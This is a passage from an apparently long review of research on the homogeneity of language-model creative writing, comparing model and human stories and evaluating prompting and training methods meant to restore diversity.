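The final dataset has 1,039 triplets of short Wikipedia plot summaries, all cases on which two language models had disagreed. Readers still found the judgments difficult. Their agreement was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33), and they chose the first candidate 58% of the time. Hatzel and colleagues estimate that a single reader was right about 78% of the time, and the best automated system matched the final labels equally often. A system based on Propp's functions reached at most 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

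Readers agreed even less about which aspects had influenced their choices, with agreement close to chance for both theme and course of action. They marked theme in 99% of cases and course of action in 70%, so judgments of "narrative similarity" may depend more on theme than on the sequence of events.

### Ten models and 44 prompts

In the study that found little effect of temperature on similarity, Thennal D K and Hatzel used this format to compare ten models with human writers. They took 44 prompts from the same Reddit forum, with two human stories of 200 to 300 words for each. Every human story had at least 100 upvotes, and the two stories for a prompt appeared within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer was likely to have copied the other. Each model wrote two stories per prompt.

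People judged 100 triplets, with two readers for each, one in India and one in Nigeria. They agreed on 86%, far more often than in the competition, probably because nobody had removed the easy cases. The table shows the comparisons that bear most directly on variety:

| Reference story by | Candidates | Triplets | Readers' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Same model or a person | 7 | Same model, 100% |
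| A model | Another model or a person | 28 | Other model, 91% |
| A model | Same model or another model | 18 | Same model, 89% |
| A person | Another person or a model | 11 | Model, 73% |

In the last row, a person's story was closer to a model's than to another person's in eight of eleven triplets. This is the most surprising result in the table, but it is weak evidence of a general pattern, because eleven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 23% of the time.

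D K and Hatzel therefore tested three automatic judges on the same triplets. GPT-5 matched human judgments 81% of the time when it read the stories. Embeddings of GPT-5's summaries of theme, events and outcome matched human judgments 82% of the time, and a small model trained on GPT-5's judgments did so 77% of the time. They used the summary embeddings to judge 53,240 triplets.

Self-similarity in this study is the share of comparisons in which a writer's story is judged more similar to that writer's other story for the same prompt than to a story from a different source. For people, the other story is by a different person. Self-similarity was between 80% and 90% for almost all the larger open and closed models, though Kimi K2.5 was lower at 73.9%. For people it was 30.8%, below the 50% that would mean no preference.

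### A story in the middle

D K and Hatzel's explanation is that the leading models write a generic story from the middle of the human range. Such a story can resemble each human story more than the human stories resemble one another. Similarly, a town in the middle of a country can be closer to every border town than most border towns are to each other.

Treating dissimilarity as squared distance makes the argument more precise. Let *h*² be the average squared distance of human stories from their own center, *m*² the same for a model's stories, and *d*² the squared distance between the two centers. If the stories are independent, the average squared distances are

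- 2*h*² between two human stories
- 2*m*² between two stories by the model
- *h*² + *m*² + *d*² between a human story and a model's.

Suppose a model's stories lie at a root-mean-square distance *m* from their center, human stories lie at *h* from theirs, and the two centers are *d* apart. Measured by average squared distance, the model's stories are closer to each other than to human stories if *m*² is less than *h*² + *d*². This can be true even when the model's stories are as varied as human ones, as long as the centers differ. Finding that a model's stories are closer to each other than to human stories is therefore weak evidence that they lack variety.

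The low figure for people is much stronger evidence. On average, a human story is closer to a model's than to another person's only if *m*² + *d*² is less than *h*², which requires the model's stories to be less spread out than the human ones. Win rates don't follow average distances exactly, but 30.8% would be hard to explain if models were as varied as people.

Measured human self-similarity depends heavily on which models are in the pool. In separate comparisons judged by GPT-5, counting only its most confident answers, it was 6.8% against closed models, 21.6% against open models of around 30 billion parameters, and 50.0% against three checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. According to the distance account, the OLMo stories are also less varied than human stories but lie farther from the human center.

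D K and Hatzel attribute the trend to scale and post-training. The three pools also differ in developer, training data and general ability, so the comparison can't separate these causes. The prompt could also explain the middle position. If models follow prompts closely and people depart from them in different ways, a model's story will share the prompt's premise with each human story, even if its plot isn't typical of what people write.

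D K and Hatzel also tried triplets in which all three stories came from different prompts. Models' stories still mostly resembled other models' stories, but GPT-5 judged the human candidate closer up to 31.9% of the time, compared with at most 3.9% when the stories shared a prompt. They attributed the weaker result to noise from the prompts, since two prompts can happen to be alike. The result is also consistent with a shared prompt causing part of the similarity.

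### One model, many authors

Like StoryScope's measure of spread, the self-similarity figures compare one model with many authors. This weakness matters less for the readers' judgments that paired different models. When one model wrote the reference story, readers chose a second model's story over a person's as the more similar one 91% of the time, so even a group of models seems to produce less varied stories than a group of authors.

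The stories' length limits what the study can show about plot. A 250-word story has room for a situation and perhaps one turn, but little for subplots or a long chain of events. Popular forum stories may also favor twists, which would make the human endings more varied than those in a random sample of people's writing.

All three automatic judges rely on GPT-5 in some way, so their agreement with one another is not independent confirmation. This is a concern because Sedaghat Payam's recoding of StoryScope roughly halved a similarity index based on Gemini's answers. GPT-5's instructions for judging triplets also included setting, tone and style, which the human readers had to ignore. But style probably doesn't explain much of the result, because the small judge's choices matched people's almost as often when it read summaries of theme, events and outcome (76%) as when it read the stories themselves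 (77%). Human readers also strongly confirmed that models' stories resemble one another. The finding about people's stories most needs more human judgments, because readers saw only 11 triplets.

The comparison between OLMo checkpoints is the most useful for judging the effect of preference tuning. The SFT checkpoint had the lowest self-similarity of any model, at 62.6%, and the checkpoints after DPO and reinforcement learning scored higher. Those two later checkpoints also wrote stories very similar to each other's. Being compared with such a similar model should have lowered their self-similarity, so the true increase after SFT may be larger than the measured one. These results are consistent with preference tuning narrowing the range of plots, though they come from one small model. D K and Hatzel left out the base model because it failed to write coherent stories or keep to the word limit,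 so the triplets can't show how much plot variety SFT had already removed.

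## Convergence across different models, and the dispute over the baseline

If different models write similar stories, switching chatbots adds little variety to what people read. D K and Hatzel's readers found this similarity in short fiction. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) claim that it extends to open-ended requests in general. Critics have since questioned whether the paper's similarity scores support that claim.

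### More than 70 models and 100 prompts

Jiang and colleagues built a set of prompts called Infinity-Chat from WildChat, the same collection of chatbot conversations that supplied many of OLMo 3's training stories. It contains 26,070 requests that each allow many acceptable answers, and about 58% ask for creative content. For the main tests, they chose 100 prompts that people had confirmed were open-ended and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They generated the answers at a temperature of 1.0, sampling only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability.

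In 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, the embeddings of the model's answers had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, averaged 0.81. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our." Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page, but that is less surprising because one company makes both.

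In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models the prompt "Write a metaphor about time," collected 50 responses from each, and plotted the 1,250 embeddings in two dimensions. Most of the responses fell in a large cluster around "time is a river," and a smaller cluster contained metaphors comparing time to a weaver. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not produce much variety if the models share training data and alignment methods.

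### One river and a long tail

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) rechecked this example. It used answers from 43 of the models, all with open weights, which Jiang and colleagues provided, and new metaphors from 15 models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Claude Fable 5 recorded what each metaphor compared time to.

| Time compared to | New sample (750 answers) | Original authors' sample (2,150 answers) |
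|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because some answers contain several metaphors and the table omits some metaphors, including the sculptor, which appeared in 18.4% of the new sample. In both samples, one metaphor dominates and many others appear occasionally, so the description of two clusters was wrong. But correcting it hardly makes the models look more varied, because two randomly chosen answers from the original sample would both mention a river about 81% of the time (0.902²).

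The long tail also comes mostly from answers that list several metaphors. In the new sample, 132 answers did this, and 26 of the 37 metaphors appeared only in such lists. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% chose the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.9, compared with 6.2 for the whole sample. The models can therefore produce other metaphors, but they usually choose the river when they give only one.

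The choice of time as the topic also favored high similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 11 other topics, including love, silence and the Internet, and each model's answers were most alike when the topic was time. However, similarity between answers from the same model averaged 0.805 over all 12 topics, so the new data reproduce the original finding of high scores within models.

### How similar are two different ideas?

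Interpreting a similarity of 0.8 requires a null, the result expected if the effect were absent. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those of answers to unrelated prompts, which had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. One such pair could be an introduction to an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt would be more similar than such a pair.

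Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. To identify these pairs, they used Claude Fable 5 to label the main idea of 100 answers to each of 15 prompts, and a clustering program to group the embeddings of answers to 50 prompts. The first row of the table gives the original paper's result for repeated answers by the same model, sampled with a method intended to increase variety.

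| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs from one model (original paper) | 81% | 61.2% |
| Different ideas, according to Claude's labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different clusters of embeddings | 61% | 32% |

A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers share an idea. But the original pairs passed that threshold about two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, so an effect remains.

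The size of that effect is easier to judge as the percentage of pairs that share an idea. Suppose 90% of pairs that share an idea score above 0.8, and 20% of pairs with different ideas do. For 61.2% of all pairs to score above 0.8, about 59% of all pairs would have to share an idea. A model would repeat itself that much if it chose among only 1.7 equally common ideas per prompt. If the 20% is replaced with the higher figure of 32%, half the pairs would share an idea, as if the model chose between two. The 90% is invented, but the calculation shows that the stricter null is compatible with a lot of repetition.

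This remaining effect concerns repetition by single models, and the evidence that different models resemble each other is weaker. The different-idea pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and the least similar models in the original study averaged 0.71. Those models' answers may therefore have been no closer than two different ideas usually are. The comparison is rough because it sets averages against medians and uses different selections of models and prompts.

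Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to each prompt came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that 50 answers picked at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is well short of the 22 expected from complete mixing, and nobody has worked out what number to expect from 25 writers with independent ideas.

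The different-idea null has its own weakness, because its pairs all come from models. If the models share a style, that style raises the similarity of different ideas too, and the null would understate how far the models have converged. It also doesn't measure how often people would choose the same idea. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models that make the comparison may be following human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through a crowdsourcing site but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from chatbots.

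One version of *Artificial Hivemind* partly answers these criticisms. It refers to "two visually prominent regions" in the plot, where Schaeffer and colleagues quote a claim about "two primary clusters." It describes the comparison with unrelated prompts as a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline." Schaeffer and colleagues also quote a passage saying that solutions are needed in training, which they dispute partly because rewording the prompt raised their diversity scores. This version instead presents changes to both training and sampling as parts of the solution. However, it keeps the original measurements and has no human answers to compare them with.

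The right null depends on the claim that a researcher wants to test:

| Comparison | What it accounts for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to unrelated prompts | General features of chatbot prose | Whether the prompt alone explains the likeness |
| Different ideas in answer to the same prompt | Topic, format and length | How often people would share an idea |
| People's answers to the same prompt | The popularity of some ideas among people | Which stage of training caused a difference |
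| Base models' answers to the same prompt | Habits learned from pretraining data | Whether people are more varied |

Comparing model responses with responses to unrelated prompts is useful mainly for checking that the measure works. To assess the fear that models will narrow human expression, researchers need to compare model responses with people's responses.

### Models and people on the same tests

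Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. The main comparison used seven models from different developers, so that including closely related models wouldn't inflate the measured similarity. Wenger and Kenett chose tests over short stories because shared phrasing habits can make stories look alike even when their content differs.

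The Alternative Uses Test asks for creative uses of an ordinary object, such as a fork. In Forward Flow, people start from a word such as "snow" and write the next word that comes to mind, then the next, for up to 20 words. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The table shows the average embedding distance between two models' answers and between two people's:

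| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Judged one at a time, the models' answers were about as original as the people's. They scored slightly higher on two tests and slightly lower on the third.

Some of the difference may come from format. The models first described uses in longer phrases than people did, so Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt. They also compared only one-word uses, and the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. This gap was about half the original but still large.

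The statistical tests overstate the certainty of the result because they treat the pairs of models as independent. There are only 21 pairs, and each of the seven models appears in six of them. The gaps are wide enough that the conclusion probably holds anyway.

Five of Meta's Llama models were hardly more alike on the Alternative Uses Test (a distance of 0.441) than models from different companies (0.445). Telling the models to be bold and original, with a promised $200 for the highest score, raised the distance between them from 0.459 to 0.576. However, telling them to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so part of the increase may come from changing the instructions at all.

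Because crowd workers may use chatbots, Wenger and Kenett compared their human answers with data other researchers had collected in person before chatbots became common. The new answers were slightly more varied on two tests and less varied on the Alternative Uses Test, so chatbot use doesn't seem to have distorted the comparison much. If some people did use chatbots, the true gap between people and models would be wider.

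The journal version, Wenger and Kenett's *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), reaches the same conclusion. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, points out that the study included only commercially available models that had gone through alignment training. The study therefore can't show whether base models would be more varied. Its lists of words and uses also reveal little about plots.

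### How much of the human range models reach

An average distance doesn't show which human answers the models miss. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, address this with two measures. They embed the human and model responses and count two responses as a match if they lie within a distance ε of each other. Then

LLM Coverage = human responses with at least one matching model response / all human responses

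In-Boundary Rate = model responses with at least one matching human response / all model responses

In the paper's illustration, four people suggest uses for a rope: "Lasso cattle," "Lasso cows and steer," "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt." A model suggests lassoing cattle, creating a swing and using the rope as a lash. Its first answer matches both human lasso answers, its second matches the swing, and its third matches none. Three of the four human answers are matched, so coverage is 3/4. Two of the model's three answers match a human one, so the In-Boundary Rate is 2/3. A model that suggested a swing a thousand times would have a perfect In-Boundary Rate but low coverage.

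Yang and colleagues set ε to the median distance from a human response to its 15th-nearest human neighbor. They also calculate how well a second group of human responses, equal in number to the model's, covers the first group. This control is important because even people's responses won't cover everything that other people write.

They tested uses for a rope, the Divergent Association Task and *Harry Potter* fan fiction of 200 to 250 words. At a temperature of 1.0, the results were as follows:

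| Task | Coverage, models | Coverage, people | In-Boundary Rate, models | In-Boundary Rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.495 | 0.889 | 0.917 | 0.900 |
| Divergent Association | 0.552 | 0.894 | 0.969 | 0.930 |
| Fan fiction | 0.534 | 0.885 | 0.959 | 0.899 |

The models covered about half of the human responses, which was 56% to 62% of what an equal number of human responses covered. At a temperature of 0.3, they covered only 21% to 40% of the human responses. At a temperature of 1.0, their In-Boundary Rates were slightly higher than people's, so a model's response was slightly more likely than a person's to be close to what others had written.

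The models fell furthest behind people on unusual responses, those far from the center of the human range. This fits D K and Hatzel's explanation that models write a generic story from the middle of that range. Pooling the models' responses helped little. Each added model covered few human responses that the others had missed, and the pool still covered less than the human sample did, even though it contained more responses.

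These figures may not hold for the strongest current models, because Yang and colleagues tested only five open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. Larger models had no consistent advantage within that range, but the study didn't include the much larger commercial systems. The figures also depend on ε. Averaged over both temperatures, the models reached 21% to 36% of the human level of coverage with a stricter definition of a match, and 60% to 70% with a looser one.

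Another problem with the fan-fiction comparison is that the models all answered one short prompt, while the human texts came from AO3, a site where writers choose their own subjects and write for other fans. That difference alone could make the human texts more varied.

A match is also weak evidence that two stories share a plot. Two people and two language models judged samples of matched and unmatched pairs. Where a model's story covered a human one, they found the events clearly similar in only 32% of pairs and the theme clearly similar in 52%. Even among the closest pairs of human stories, the events were clearly similar in only 42%. The coverage of 0.534 therefore probably overstates the share of human plots that the models reproduced.

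The human passages that Qwen2.5-7B covered were more likely to mention Hogwarts or well-known characters and contained more dialogue. The passages it missed were more likely to include sentence fragments and characters from outside the series.

### Three years of models

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) asked whether models from different companies are growing more alike. They collected responses to the Alternative Uses Test and the 100 Infinity-Chat prompts from 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They divided the release dates into nine periods and compared models from different companies within each period.

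The average embedding distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last on the Alternative Uses Test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the Infinity-Chat prompts. To check that the trend didn't depend on a few models, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each family, and the distance fell every time.

The objection to *Artificial Hivemind* applies only partly to this study. Since the prompts stayed the same, any similarity they cause should be present in every period and can't explain a decline. The trend is therefore stronger evidence than a single high score.

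But a change in format could produce the same decline. Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text. If newer models write longer lists, each list will include more of the common uses, and the lists will look more alike even if the models have the same range of ideas. On longer answers, the embedding model, all-MiniLM, may compare only the openings, so newer models may look more alike because their answers begin in similar ways. Labeling the ideas in each response, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for the metaphors, would distinguish these effects from a real loss of ideas.

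Each model also answered each prompt only once, and the earliest periods contain few models, so individual models strongly influence the start of the trend. The decline on the Infinity-Chat prompts is too small to mean much without further work.

The study includes no human answers, but Wenger and Kenett used the same embedding model and a similar test, and found an average distance of 0.738 between people's answers. If the two sets of distances are comparable, models' answers were already much more alike than people's in 2023.

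### Why separately built models might agree

Models from different companies could be alike for several reasons. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of AI models' legal judgments, points to overlapping web data, similar pretraining objectives and overlapping alignment procedures. It calls homogeneity "a structural consequence of contemporary model design and training practices," but listing what models share doesn't show which of these factors make them alike.

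Dolan reports that Wenger favors shared data as the explanation, arguing that today's models are "all trained on roughly the same data" because developers collect it from the internet. Base models trained on similar text should learn similar probabilities. Suppose 40% of the metaphors for time in that text are about rivers, and six other metaphors make up 10% each. Two base models that learned these shares perfectly would both choose the river 16% of the time, without influencing each other.

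Shared tuning methods could magnify such a common starting point. If each company's post-training in effect cubed the probabilities and rescaled them, the river's probability would rise from 40% to 91%, and the two models would both choose it about 84% of the time. Either SFT or preference tuning could sharpen the probabilities in this way. Companies might also reward the same features, which would make their models alike even if they started out different.

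In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with the scores of six reward models. The scores correlated less with human ratings among answers that people considered similarly good. A reward model may therefore favor one of two answers that people consider equally good, and at a low β even a small difference in reward can make one answer dominate. If several companies' reward models have the same bias, their language models would converge on the same answers. However, correlations usually fall among items of similar quality because there is less variation to predict, so the result is weak evidence that reward models have a special problem with equally good answers.

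Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output, can make models converge more directly. It can pass on habits that are rare in human writing, such as using the name Elara. The river metaphor is weak evidence of distillation because it is so common in human text. Unusual names or phrases that appear in several companies' models would be better evidence, although the companies might also have collected the same chatbot text from the web. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the trend they report could reflect distillation, shared data or shared techniques.

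None of these studies isolates the effect of preference tuning, because they don't compare models before and after it. Researchers could do this by giving the same prompts to several companies' base models and to checkpoints saved after SFT and again after preference tuning. If the base models agreed as often as the final ones, shared pretraining data would be enough to explain the similarity. If agreement rose mainly between the SFT and preference-tuning checkpoints, preference tuning would be the likelier cause. Jiang and colleagues list a comparison of this kind among their plans for future work.

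## Experiments that try to restore diversity

Attempts to restore diversity also provide evidence about what preference tuning does to a model. If a new prompt brings varied stories back, the model could still write them, and tuning had only made them unlikely. If only retraining helps, tuning may have erased the variety from the model's weights, or suppressed it too strongly for a prompt to bring it back. Results from retraining are harder to interpret, because new data can teach a model stories it could never write before.

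### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse, also devised a prompting method called verbalized sampling. The user asks for five stories, each with a probability, instead of one story. The user can also ask only for unusual answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10. The method assumes that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request, so a request for one story produces a stock story, but a request for a range of stories should produce a range close to the one the base model learned.

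In one example, the story had to begin with "Without a goodbye." Three direct answers all opened with a woman named Elara vanishing and a man named Liam finding her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story had a best friend announcing a move to Patagonia by email, another had the last star in the universe going out, and a third had a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

The main test used 100 story openings, with 30 continuations of each. Across stories, poems and jokes, the average embedding distance was 1.6 to 2.1 times as large as with direct prompts. The basic version of the method lowered the quality scores that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave, though less for larger models.

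People saw a smaller difference. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of stories 2.74 on average with direct prompts and 3.06 with verbalized sampling. The raters used definitions of diversity based on plot, style, and setup and punchline, but the paper is unclear about whether they judged stories by plot or by style. A study in which people compared plot summaries, with names and settings removed, would show whether the plots differed more with verbalized sampling.

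A plain request for five stories scored 2.76, barely above direct prompting, so asking for probabilities seems to help with fiction, though it may not help elsewhere. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers, also asking for probabilities lowered its coverage of the correct ones from 92.8% to 87.2%. For a small Llama model, coverage rose from 92.4% to 93.8%.

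The most direct evidence about what causes homogenization comes from poems. Zhang and colleagues compared checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. With direct prompts, the score was 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, while with verbalized sampling it stayed at about 30% after both stages. DPO therefore roughly halved the diversity of directly prompted poems, but verbalized sampling recovered nearly all of that loss. The score still remained about 15 points below the base model's. That gap was already present after SFT, and some of it may reflect incoherent text from the base model. These scores measure embedding distances, so testing whether plot diversity is also recoverable after DPO would require repeating the comparison on stories with coded plots.

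### Rewording the request

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change training, partly because a sampling method called min-p hadn't removed the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues tested simpler changes in their reassessment of the paper. They replied that the human ratings that min-p's own developers collected show no gain in diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other remedies.

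They then reworded the prompt "Write a metaphor about [topic]" in five ways and tested the versions on 15 models and 12 topics. One version asked for a metaphor without clichés. Another told the model to work out what most language models would write and do something else. All five raised embedding diversity on most measures. The largest gain came from telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The effective number of independent directions in each model's embeddings rose by about two-thirds, from 17.4 to 28.9.

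The number of ideas rose much less. When a language model labeled the main idea of each answer, the effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt, a change small enough to be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable answers to about 35% under the most effective prompts. But the share of answers that the labeler couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some may have contained new ideas, and others may just have been obscure. The study didn't measure the quality of the metaphors.

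### Asking for a different story

D K and Hatzel tried similar remedies on whole stories, using the triplet comparisons described earlier. They had the models in each pool take turns writing. Each model saw all the earlier stories for the prompt, including those by other models, and had to write one as different from them as possible. Self-similarity fell, but the models' stories remained much closer to one another than to people's.

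The same paper also varied the temperature for three OLMo 3 checkpoints. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the SFT checkpoint's self-similarity from 99.2% to 76.9%, but barely changed the self-similarity of the checkpoints after DPO and reinforcement learning. Top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, had no consistent effect on any of the three.

The highest temperature in this test was the ordinary setting of 1, so the test shows how much low temperatures reduce variety, but not whether a very high one would restore it. Lowering the temperature reduced the SFT checkpoint's variety, but the later checkpoints had little to lose, as if preference tuning had already lowered the temperature. This fits the theory that tuning concentrates probability on the likeliest whole answers, which can make a plot too unlikely to appear in ordinary sampling even if the model could still write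 it.

### Why prompts seem to work in some studies and not in others

Prompts may change the features that embeddings measure without changing the plots. Schaeffer and colleagues' results support part of this explanation, since embedding diversity rose far more than the number of ideas did. Triplet comparisons also reflect plot more closely than full-text embeddings do.

However, asking for a different story can also fail to increase diversity as measured by embeddings. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, repeatedly asked GPT-4o for stories far from its earlier ones. By embedding distance, the stories still grouped with the low-diversity output of other commercial models. The type of prompt therefore matters as well as the measure. Asking for a range of stories may draw on more of what the model learned than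 asking it to avoid earlier stories, which may produce the next most typical one.

Triplets also measure relative similarity, so they can miss a real improvement. Suppose human stories have an average squared distance of 1 from their center, a model's stories have an average squared distance of 0.2 from theirs, and the squared distance between the centers is 0.2. The average squared distance is then 0.4 between two of the model's stories and 1.4 between a model story and a human one. If a prompt triples the model's spread to 0.6, those averages rise to 1.2 and 1.8. The model's stories are still closer to one another than to human stories on average, so many triplets would come out the same way.

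The results are also uncertain because D K and Hatzel judged these tests with their small preference model, the least accurate of their three automatic judges. They had trained it on stories written in response to ordinary prompts, so it may be less reliable on stories that models deliberately made unusual.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that prompting recovered some, but not all, of the variety that tuned models had lost. They had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of various sizes write stories beginning "Once upon a time." A language model then labeled each story on eight attributes, including location, genre, narrative structure and the main character's name. Having a tuned model brainstorm first, or write several different stories in one conversation, raised the average entropy of the labels, but not to the level of its base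 model.

The reported score averages all eight attributes, so new names and locations could account for the whole improvement. A simple test would be to report the score for narrative structure separately. A better test would show readers two pairs of plot summaries, one pair from ordinary prompts and one from verbalized sampling, and ask which pair has more similar plots. This would measure the change in plot similarity directly, regardless of how far the stories were from human ones.

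### Drawing a plan before the words

Sampling temperature acts on one token at a time, but getting a different plot requires choosing it before the words. *Intent Factored Generation* first samples keywords or a summary at a high temperature, then generates an answer that fits them.

Springer and colleagues built a similar step into training. During pretraining, they placed short tags before each passage for features such as its topic, location and actions. During SFT, the model learned to write answers that fit the tags but mostly didn't learn which tags to choose, so its choice of subjects stayed close to what it had learned in pretraining. When it answers a user, the model writes the tags first and then the story.

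| Model with 2.5 billion parameters | Average entropy of story labels |
|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.88 |
| After training with tags | 8.30 |
| The same model, writing without tags | 7.01 |

Training with tags closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model. Average accuracy on standard knowledge and reasoning tests was almost unchanged, at 62.3% compared with 62.4%. The last two rows come from the same weights, so most of the variety was present in the model but appeared only when the model sampled a plan first. The method did little for models pretrained without tags, so developers can't simply add it to an existing model. Springer and colleagues tested it with SFT alone, so the results don't show whether the variety would survive preference tuning. As with their prompting experiment, entropy for narrative structure alone would be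 a better measure of plot variety.

### Preference training that favors unusual answers

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), by Lanchantin and colleagues, changes preference tuning itself by selecting different answers for the training pairs. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO might pair the best answer with the worst. DivPO takes a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, then trains the model to prefer the most unusual answer in the high group over the most common one in the low group. If scores run from 0 to 10 and each group covers 20% of that range, the preferred answer is the most unusual one that scores at least 8. Developers can define "unusual" by the answer's probability, by how rare its words are, or by a language model's judgment.

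DivPO produced 74.6% more story diversity than standard training, with similar win rates for quality. One of the story tasks asked only for five keywords that could appear in a story with a given title. Its measures were repetition, distinct words and entropy, so they can't show whether full plots would differ. Researchers could test that by coding the plots of full stories written to the same titles.

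Chung and colleagues kept all the pairs but gave more weight to those whose preferred story was unusual. They calculated each story's deviation, which is its average embedding distance from other stories written to the same prompt, and rescaled the deviations to have a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. They then multiplied each pair's contribution to the DPO loss by the deviation of the preferred story. If four stories have average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, subtracting the minimum and dividing by the new average gives weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. Pairs that favor the most typical story therefore have no effect on training.

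The training data were human stories from a Reddit writing forum, with readers' votes as the measure of quality. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports 23% more diversity and a 5% lower quality score. The best model, with 8 billion parameters, came close to the human stories in semantic diversity. When the data had at most four stories per prompt, quality fell further, probably because too many pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight fixed this but reduced diversity somewhat.

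Because the researchers used the same embedding model to set the weights and to measure the result, the human check matters more than usual. Five of the paper's authors compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had written them. They always rated the new model's set as more diverse than GPT-4o's. Against ordinary DPO, they chose the new model 62% of the time and ordinary DPO 26% of the time, but they barely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12). Summaries remove most of the style, so this comparison comes closer to testing plot than embeddings do. It would be a proper test of plot if the readers were independent and judged only the events.

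Even ordinary DPO, trained on these human stories, gave more diverse results than GPT-4o and the other commercial models in the study. DPO at a β of 0.1 can therefore avoid the sameness of commercial chatbots, at least when the data contain many human stories per prompt.

Slocum and colleagues changed the objective instead of the data. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, splits the KL penalty into a cross-entropy term, which keeps the model near its starting distribution, and an entropy term, which rewards variety. The entropy term gets its own coefficient, α, and the optimum becomes

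π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^(β/α) × exp(*r*(*y*)/α)

When α equals β, this is the ordinary optimum. In the earlier example of two equally likely plots, ordinary tuning at a β of 0.1 gave the plot preferred by 60% of raters 98% of the probability. Raising α to 0.2 lowers that to 88%, and raising it to 1 lowers it to 60%, which matches the share of raters. The method also helps when two plots have equal rewards. With α at 0.2, a plot that starts fifteen times as likely as the other ends up about four times as likely.

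Soft Preference Learning works like a temperature applied to whole texts, so it does less damage than raising the temperature of each token. Asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO model kept writing about a Dr. Amelia and her father. At a token temperature of 1.4, some of its stories broke down into fragments of code and meaningless symbols. Soft Preference Learning gave more varied names, genders and family relationships, with much less garbled text, although quality still declined at high values of α. But the published examples from both methods share a basic plot, in which a devoted doctor faces a relative's illness or decline, so counting distinct events and outcomes would be more informative than counting names or relationships.

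Later methods also reward variety directly. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) train for quality and variety of meaning together in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. DivLM, from *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, rewards a set of stories for differing in genre, tone, style and named entities, but only if each story passes a quality threshold. It raised diversity scores by an average of more than 9% over other methods while preserving quality. DivLM doesn't reward differences in events, so a model could get the full reward by telling the same plot as a comedy, a thriller and a romance with different names.

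*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* provides the most direct evidence that a model can improve on the usual diversity scores while its stories keep the same shape. It examines two features that word counts and embeddings can miss, a story's emotional arc and its opening. Both still converged in a model trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. A preliminary analysis attributes this convergence to hidden preferences in the reward that training exploits and amplifies. The evidence is limited because an emotional arc is only part of a plot.

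### Models that are too varied

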